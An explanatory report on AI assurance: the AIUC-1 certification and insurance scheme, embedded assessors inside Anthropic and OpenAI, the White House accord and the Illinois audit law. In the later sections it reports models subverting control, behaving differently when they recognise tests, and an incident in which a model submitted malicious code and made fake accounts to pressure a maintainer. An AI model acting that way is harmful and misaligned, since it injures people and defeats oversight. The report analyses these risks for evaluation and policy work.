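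Schellman, the first firm AIUC authorised to audit against the standard, says a consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders developed it. Another audit firm, Sensiba, says the standard changes every quarter to keep up with new research and incidents.

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps companies get certified, reports 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls under these requirements. Which controls apply depends on what the agent can do, so more should apply to an agent that moves money than to one that only answers questions.

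The most useful independent analysis is Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, explains that the standard covers risks that older security certificates leave out. These include prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text the agent reads, and unauthorised actions by the agent.

Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 includes tests of the agent itself. But Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of its controls on safety and society. A buyer therefore has to read the report to learn which controls AIUC tested and which the vendor only described.

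### One agent from scope to policy

Suppose a vendor sells an agent that answers phone calls for online shops and can issue refunds.

| Step | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which agent and tools to certify | Vendor | At the start |
| Look for gaps in policies and safeguards | AIUC, with the vendor | Before the audit |
| Test the agent's behaviour | AIUC | At the start, then at least quarterly |
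| Collect evidence and write the report | Audit firm that the vendor chooses | Yearly |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC | After the audit |
| Sell the insurance | AIUC, backed by traditional insurers | After certification |

The vendor has a lot of freedom over the audit's scope. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", and Zeltser points out that the vendor can also choose which tools and data the audit covers. The refund vendor might get the agent's conversations certified and leave out the tool that sends the money. A shop that saw only the certificate could miss that omission.

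AIUC's staff then perform an initial gap assessment. Schellman estimates that the whole process takes about four to eight weeks for most organisations. If AIUC's staff told the vendor how to close the gaps and then judged the result, they would be giving the kind of advice that ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers to give.

The number of tests varies widely. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, reports 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, while KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 for its platform aIQ Capture. Neither total shows how many tests the agent failed. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) describes the tests as adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. Like the red-teaming of Changi Airport's chatbot, they therefore don't estimate how often an agent fails in ordinary use.

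AIUC accredits the auditors itself. They include Sensiba (2026), which gained full accreditation in November, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* similarly combines adversarial testing with an audit. Some of these firms hold outside accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 work, but that does not cover AIUC-1. The quarterly tests are an advantage over a yearly visit, but Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should also ask for the latest test results.

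Certification makes the vendor eligible for insurance. AIUC's first policy went to ElevenLabs and covers financial losses from hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact) and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). ElevenLabs says the policy covers agents its customers deploy. A similar policy for the refund vendor might pay out if the agent promised a shop's customers money that the shop did not owe them.

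The policy would leave some costs with the vendor or the shop. Agent Insured, a site that promotes another certification method, says that fines under the EU's AI Act are uninsurable and that an AIUC-1 audit does not produce the technical file the Act requires. A shop would need to read the policy to learn how much the policy pays per claim and whether it covers a refund error that involved no false statement.

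### What the accountants add

In October 2026 AIUC announced a joint certification with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an examination in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls over matters such as security. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). According to the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, the certification is a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

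Accountants need criteria before they can give an opinion, and the Journal of Accountancy has noted that criteria for AI are hard to choose because there is no comprehensive framework. AIUC-1 supplies a list of criteria, and the accountants in turn bring professional rules that AIUC did not write and cannot waive.

These attestation rules require the accountant to be independent of the client and to gather enough evidence for the opinion. The AICPA's ethics committee clarified the independence requirements from June 2026. The AICPA's standard-setters have also proposed stronger provisions on evidence and risk assessment, but these were still drafts in late August, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026). Accounting firms also undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect a sample of their work, and the AICPA has told reviewers how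 to look for problems in SOC 2 engagements.

Peer review is closer to the repeat measurements in Gujarat than anything in AIUC-1 alone, although reviewers mostly examine the accountant's files and don't retest the agent. Peer review also hasn't removed the pressure to work cheaply. According to the Journal of Accountancy, accountants have warned that promises of "fast and easy" SOC work threaten its credibility.

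The accountants' independence rules also don't apply to AIUC. If AIUC keeps running the technical tests, the accountant's opinion will depend partly on results from the company that sells the insurance. An accountant could reduce this dependence by repeating some tests or by hiring a specialist to do so.

### How a premium could reward honest testing

The argument for insurance is that it puts a price on risk. Neely writes that "the premium becomes the audit." He also writes that nobody will deploy an agent that nobody will insure, which is too strong because a company can choose to go without insurance. A simple calculation shows how the price could work.

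Suppose a careful vendor's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, and a careless vendor's agent has a 10% chance. The expected yearly losses are $20,000 and $100,000. If the insurer needs 20% of each premium for its costs and profit, it divides the expected loss by 0.8:

| What the insurer knows | Careful vendor's premium | Careless vendor's premium |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is which | $25,000 | $125,000 |
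| Only that half of the agents are of each kind | $75,000 | $75,000 |

An insurer that can't tell the agents apart overcharges the careful vendor by $50,000. That vendor may go without insurance, leaving the insurer with the careless ones and forcing it to raise its price. An accurate test would be worth up to $50,000 a year to the careful vendor. It would also give the careless vendor a reason to improve its agent, since doing so could save $100,000 a year.

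A lenient test would lose the insurer money. If the insurer mistook the careless vendor's agent for a good one, it would collect $25,000 and set aside $20,000 of that for claims, but the expected claims would be $100,000. AIUC's founders use this argument to defend their business model, because AIUC would bear the losses on agents it certified.

### Who carries the loss

AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. The security specialist Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate their debt, a practice that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. TBPN Digest, in a favourable account, names Moody's ratings as one of AIUC's models.

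The founders' answer is fair, since a rating agency did not have to compensate investors when a highly rated bond failed. But the strength of that answer depends on how much of each loss AIUC covers itself. In the example above, wrongly certifying the careless agent adds $80,000 a year to expected claims. If AIUC covered all of this, the added claims would exceed its $30,000 profit on the certification. If the traditional insurers behind AIUC covered 90%, the mistake would cost AIUC only $8,000, leaving it a net gain of $22,000.

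The other insurers would then have the strongest reason to check AIUC's tests. They could demand the raw results, rerun some of the tests, or make AIUC keep a larger share of the losses. The founders' argument also fails for a certified agent whose vendor buys no policy, because AIUC pays nothing when that agent causes harm.

Insurance is also a weak incentive where victims are unlikely to make claims, such as job applicants who never learn that a screening tool was biased.

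### Claims data and very large losses

The premium calculation assumed that the insurer knew the chance of a loss. Car insurers can estimate this from millions of past accidents, but agents are new and change often. Suppose AIUC insured 100 similar agents for a year and paid two claims. The true yearly claim rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%, so a fair premium for a $1 million loss could be from about $3,000 to $88,000.

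AIUC appears to be looking for a substitute for real loss data. In GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, one segment covers the insurance market Lloyd's of London and "synthetic loss data", which presumably means simulated losses. Simulations can show how an agent might fail and what one failure would cost, but they are less useful for estimating how often real users will trigger it. The insurer would still have to check its estimates against actual claims.

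Neely repeats the warning that a $20 coding agent could cause $200 million of damage. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 million would lose no more from that accident than from one causing $1 million of damage, so it has no extra financial reason to test for the larger accident, even though society would want that test most.

Many agents may also fail at once because they run on the same model. Suppose AIUC insured 1,000 of the careful vendors' agents and collected $25 million a year in premiums. If one faulty model update caused a $1 million loss at each of 100 agents, the claims would come to $100 million, four times the year's premiums. In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC agrees that correlated behaviour and dependence on a few suppliers are among the risks of AI in finance. An insurer can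 limit such losses by capping the number of agents it covers on any one model, but this also limits how much of the market it can serve.

### Exclusions and the lesson of cyber insurance

Other insurers have responded to the uncertainty by excluding AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader clause that would exclude almost any use of AI from some of its professional and management liability policies.

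Exclusions may help AIUC, because a vendor that has lost its ordinary cover has more reason to buy a specialist policy and go through the tests. But they also suggest that some experienced insurers would rather avoid the risk than measure it, and narrowing a policy can protect the insurer without making any agent safer.

Insurers are moving in different directions on AI. In September 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy, part of a rollout it had announced in June, according to *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (Recamara, 2026). Explicit cover is clearer for customers than a policy that doesn't mention AI, which can lead to disputes after a loss about whether it is covered.

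Supporters of AIUC often point to older industries. The newsletter Why You Should Join compares AIUC's work with car crash tests, the security rules for payment cards, and SOC 2. Insurers fund one American crash-test programme, but the government runs another, and the law requires seat belts. Card companies can enforce their security rules by refusing to process a shop's payments. These cases support having standards, but they are weaker evidence that insurers can enforce them on their own.

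Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, and its record is mixed. MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021), in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, concluded that it had improved companies' security less than policymakers had hoped. After heavy losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, many insurers began to require protections such as a second login step. This suggests that insurers tighten their requirements when claims become expensive, but customers may have suffered years of losses by then.

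AIUC could provide better evidence by publishing the number and size of claims on its certified agents, grouped by the agents' test results. If agents that did well in the tests led to fewer claims, other insurers could rely on the tests when setting premiums, and vendors would no longer need to buy the certificate and the policy from the same company.

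## Outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AIUC publishes the requirements an AI agent has to meet, so customers can check what its testers looked for. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have no such shared list. In autumn 2026, two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies. These embedded assessors can study models and records that the public never sees, on terms the companies accepted voluntarily.

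### Why assessors want to work inside

Until recently, outside testers often received a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model could do serious damage, such as tampering with its successor's training, while only the developer's own staff are using it. Much of the risk also depends on the company rather than the model, for example on whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

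Apollo has a stake in this argument because it is now one of OpenAI's assessors. But the point about monitoring is strong, since nobody can inspect a company's monitoring by sending prompts to a finished model.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same on 12 September (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

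### METR's place at Anthropic

Anthropic chose METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The company argues that it can't publish some information relevant to safety, because the information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, and that independent experts should therefore read it and publish their conclusions.

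Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess. Brundage and colleagues had feared that such a strict rule would leave too few qualified auditors.

METR takes no fee from Anthropic for the work and is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. This avoids the problem in Gujarat, where auditors depended on fees from the plants they inspected. But METR's research depends on access to frontier models, so a company that disliked its findings could still hurt it by restricting that access.

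Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

These assessors are less independent than bank examiners, who work for a regulator and whom a bank can't send away. In September, before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. Gyges also thought METR's ties to Anthropic would probably disqualify an accountant. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

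The lack of a veto answers part of this criticism, because Anthropic can't simply suppress a report it dislikes. But Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily and can presumably leave it, and an assessor with friends at the company may find it harder to write a damning report.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models). Each has an agreed scope and publishes its own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

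Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods developers use to align and control them. They want to know whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can bring them out, whether they happen when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

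Transluce has a narrower task: it will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail, enough to compare them with METR's work at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents |
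| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December; fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Funding | No payment; free use of models | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| What the company can redact | Non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor can disclose about redactions | Whether findings depended on redacted material | Whether OpenAI's restrictions affected the conclusions |

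Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so a refusal would at least hurt OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI also approves Transluce's individual staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is reasonable for people who will handle secrets, but it gives the company some influence over who assesses it.

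The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will see at least one of them. If it found that such a model deceived the staff who used it, the public wouldn't learn this from Transluce's report. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access and redactions. This is a useful safeguard, but the committee belongs to the same organisation.

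Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also contrasts Altman's promise with a pilot that appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz considers the four assessors credible and their investigations valuable, but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. He hopes the pilot will lead to broader access, and Transluce's plan for 2027 suggests it might.

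### What METR found

OpenAI's pilot is too new to have produced results from Transluce or Apollo, but METR published findings from inside Anthropic on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. If AI helps build the next generation of AI, models could improve faster than the company can test them.

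The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They started on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

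METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence is an index of model capabilities that has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only one way of analysing the data; other ways gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

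The assessors could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August, Anthropic publicly said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version of its report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above 2 seemed plausible.

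METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's "less than two". Anthropic's wording was not false, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. Only someone with access to the private report could have pointed this out, which is the best evidence so far that embedding assessors is worthwhile.

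The assessment also shows how Anthropic's right to redact limits what readers can check. METR could freely state its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another assessor might have read it differently. A second team with the same access could check METR's interpretation, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings.

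### Promises in place of a standard

METR could check a claim, but it could not pass or fail Anthropic, because no standard limits how fast a company may improve its models. In a passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei described the evaluators' wider role similarly, saying they would verify that the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is still assurance because the commitments exist before the assessment, although the company being assessed wrote them.

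Suppose a developer promises to monitor every session in which its staff use an unreleased model, and an assessor finds that it monitors 97% of them. The developer has broken its promise, while a competitor that promised to monitor "most" sessions and monitors 60% has kept its own. Someone who read only those two conclusions would trust the competitor more, even though it monitors a smaller share of sessions. An embedded assessor can reduce this problem by reporting the percentages and judging whether each promise was adequate, but that judgment depends on expert opinion rather than an agreed threshold.

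When an assessment has no pass mark, readers need to know how thorough it was. In January, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a four-level scale, which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the non-profit he leads, has promoted. METR's first assessment, which drew on internal records and staff interviews, resembles the second level, though it answered only one question about one company. Transluce's six-week assessment fits the first level in length, but Transluce will see more of the models' reasoning than that level requires.

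An assessment can be deep without being fully independent. Although donors pay for METR's work, it would miss the top grade for independence in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* because Anthropic chose it and granted the access.

More than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations have signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter on how such assessors should work. They want evaluators to have full editorial control, no payment that depends on their findings and no other significant business with the developer. A large consultancy such as Accenture would have to show that it meets the last condition. The signatories also ask each developer to embed several organisations and let them explain where they disagree, which would help with ambiguous evidence like METR's.

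Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the same forum. Evaluators are thus starting to agree on how assessors should work, but not on how safe a model must be.

### When a model recognises the test

Even a well-placed assessor may get misleading results if the model realises it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute encountered this problem after one of its own tests went wrong in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

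The institute's researchers then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were in a test.

The second result makes the first harder to interpret. Suppose a model would attack in 10% of real situations but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will attack in 2% of them. A newer version that behaves the same in real situations but recognises 95% of tests will attack in only 0.5% of them, which would look to the tester like a fourfold improvement. The newer Claude models may be safer, but a lower attack rate in tests doesn't prove that they are.

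One remedy is to count only the runs in which the model does not mention a test. Out of 1,000 runs with the newer version, this would leave about 50, with perhaps five attacks. The 95% confidence interval would be about 4% to 21%, which is too wide to be very useful. The model may also suspect a test without mentioning it.

Recognition can also distort the result in the other direction. A model may attack because it thinks the situation is a simulation in which nobody can get hurt. That explanation would offer little reassurance about the July incident, because the software project was real.

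Embedded assessors have some advantages when a model may suspect it is being tested. Transluce can read a model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and look for signs of that suspicion. Apollo plans to look for subversion during internal deployment, when the models may be doing real work. But a model could also notice this monitoring. Apollo's earlier research with OpenAI found that awareness of oversight, like awareness of tests, affects how models behave.

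### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote the accord's main provisions. The companies promised "robust internal controls" and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls were working. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. The signatories added that it might make sense to make these steps law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes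 it as self-regulation. Its audits are therefore voluntary, unlike the compulsory ones that some American legislators want.

OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of keeping this promise, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. The claim is hard to judge because the accord does not define a suitable auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) calls this a critical gap. She runs Schellman, the audit firm that certified Anthropic's management system under ISO/IEC 42001, and objects that the accord has no rules on who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or leave the biggest risks out of scope.

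Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent review of assessors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. A research organisation like METR might then have to go through a process designed for audit firms. Schellman would gain from such rules because it sells accredited AI assurance, but Desai's objection is still sound. She concedes that assurance professionals lack some of evaluators' technical knowledge, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

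The evaluators' own proposals partly address her objection, since the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions cover conflicts of interest and transparency. But these conditions bind only the companies and assessors that accept them. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said assessors need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

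*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines for the accord that the White House published in December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. It should also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

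The order of these dates is awkward because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check, and its board may review compliance before the auditor has had time to examine anything. The company also sets those standards itself. Starting early would be useful if the auditor could tell the company that a proposed standard was too weak, but an auditor that helped write the standard would later be judging its own advice.

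## Illinois and the US bills on compulsory audits and licensed auditors

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to have a yearly outside audit, which the companies in the White House accord have only promised. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), on 6 July 2026. SB 315 is the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper (2026). Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In Congress, a bipartisan group has proposed a national system in which the government would license those who assess the biggest developers.

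### Who needs an audit, and of what

Illinois requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that had revenue above $500 million, together with their affiliates, in the previous calendar year. The law therefore doesn't cover a vendor whose CV-screening tool runs on a model rented from another company, or a developer whose models all took less computing to train, however capable those models are.

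The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

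The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The company sets the thresholds and safeguards itself. An auditor can report that a developer broke its promise to test whether a model could help with biological weapons, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the promise was strict enough.

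Illinois can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less or to make vaguer promises. The Act partly offsets this by requiring developers to publish any material change to the framework within 30 days and justify it.

### Who performs the audit, and who sees the result

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", have demonstrated competence, and have experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models. Nobody licenses the auditors or checks their work, and a developer can keep the same one indefinitely, so an auditor could still be lenient to keep a client, as many pollution auditors in Gujarat apparently were.

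The developer must give the auditor all the material she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It can make her read the material on its premises and forbid her to take notes or copies. This protects secrets but would make it hard for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the Act.

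The developer can redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cyber security, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies each redaction. State officials can request the report, but the Act lets the developer keep the redactions in their copy too. Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If a developer did the same in Illinois, the attorney general might have to decide whether to sue without seeing that evidence.

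Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the Act. Failures such as not having an audit or not following the framework carry a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a moderately thorough audit of a frontier developer costs at least that much. A developer that cared only about money might therefore skip its first audit. Bad publicity and the larger fines for repeat violations are probably better deterrents.

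Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit start a year later. The Act requires the developer to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### How California and New York stop short of an audit

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are very similar to the Illinois law apart from the audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same core template. Large developers must publish a framework, report on new models and tell the authorities about serious safety incidents.

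The template requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors and to disclose how far they were involved in assessing each new model. But a developer in California or New York could apparently comply by disclosing that it had used none. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois was the first state to make the outside check compulsory. In the other two states, officials checking whether a company has followed its framework have to rely on the company's own statements, whistleblowers or an investigation.

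### Whether there are enough auditors

The main practical objection to the Illinois law is that it requires an audit by a profession that hardly exists. Tech Jack Solutions says the "audit ecosystem" the law needs does not yet exist at scale. The law also refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants have for financial statements but nobody has agreed on for frontier AI frameworks.

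The usual reply is that the law allows time to build expertise. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculates that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half. A firm date also guarantees assessors customers, which should ease the weak demand that the Certification Working Group complained about.

The profession probably wouldn't need to be large. METR used about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or about 27.5 person-weeks, to answer one question about Anthropic. If each of the ten subjects in a framework took as much work, an audit would need 275 person-weeks, or about six people for a year. Ten developers would then need about 60 auditors. This is probably an overestimate, because some subjects would take much less time than METR's question did. Finding 60 people is feasible, but they would need rare skills and no financial ties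 to the developers.

Part of the audit is the kind of work that ISO/IEC 42001 auditors already do, such as checking whether a committee approved a release or whether staff followed a security procedure. A firm with that experience could hire specialists for the technical questions, and the Act allows for this by counting contractors towards an auditor's experience.

Having many poor auditors is a bigger concern than having too few auditors. New York City ordered bias audits before there was a settled method for doing them. Employers still found auditors, but some of them used random numbers as test data. Illinois requires more competence from auditors than New York City did, but it has not made any agency responsible for deciding which auditors are competent.

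### Regulatory markets

Licensing auditors is one way to keep out poor ones. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version of this that they call regulatory markets. The government would set target outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private firms to make sure that companies achieve them. Every company would have to hire a licensed firm but could choose which one. The firms would design their own rules and tests and compete for clients. The government would supervise the firms and withdraw the licence of any whose clients missed the target.

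Competition could improve testing methods, because a firm that found a cheaper way to detect a model's dangerous capabilities could charge less and win clients. A firm could also update its tests within weeks, while a public agency might need months to change a rule. The sponsors of the first congressional draft make this argument in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), which describes private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

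But competition could also favor lenient verifiers. Suppose a strict verifier would probably delay a model's release by a month, costing the developer $100 million in sales, while a lenient one would approve it at once. Even if the lenient verifier charged $5 million more, the developer would save $95 million by hiring it. The strict verifier could not make up that difference by lowering its fee.

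Hadfield and Clark address this by having the government monitor outcomes. How well that works depends on how often failures happen. Suppose the government allows self-driving cars one serious crash per million miles. A fleet that just meets this limit will have about 50 serious crashes in 50 million miles. If a lenient verifier approves cars that are twice as dangerous, its client's fleet will have about 100, and officials will notice within a year.

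Catastrophes are too rare for officials to judge verifiers by outcomes. If a strict verifier's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is a 99% chance that they will cause none in ten years. If a lenient verifier's clients have a 1% chance each year, there is still a 90% chance that they will cause none. After ten years without a catastrophe, officials would have almost no evidence about which verifier was lenient. For catastrophic risks, they would therefore have to judge the verifiers' methods, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

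In California, SB 813 would have let private bodies designated by the state certify AI models, and an early version offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct. Neither bill would have required developers to be audited. Illinois became the first state to require this when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315. Virginia has passed a law on independent verification organisations (IVOs), the usual American name for licensed private verifiers, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the law only requires officials to study whether such a system would work.

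### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have required every developer with a frontier model and revenue above $500 million to hire an IVO. The IVO would have checked twice a year whether the developer was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Illinois does not require the second check.

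Accounts of the draft differ on who would license the IVOs. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* calls them "state-licensed", which could mean that states such as Illinois or Texas would issue the licences. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* assigns licensing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the federal Commerce Department. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass, partly because leading House Democrats opposed it.

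On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, announced in the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred it to committee the same day. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs instead of CAISI. The bill also separates the two checks:

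| | Compliance audit | Assessment by an IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Which frontier developers | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
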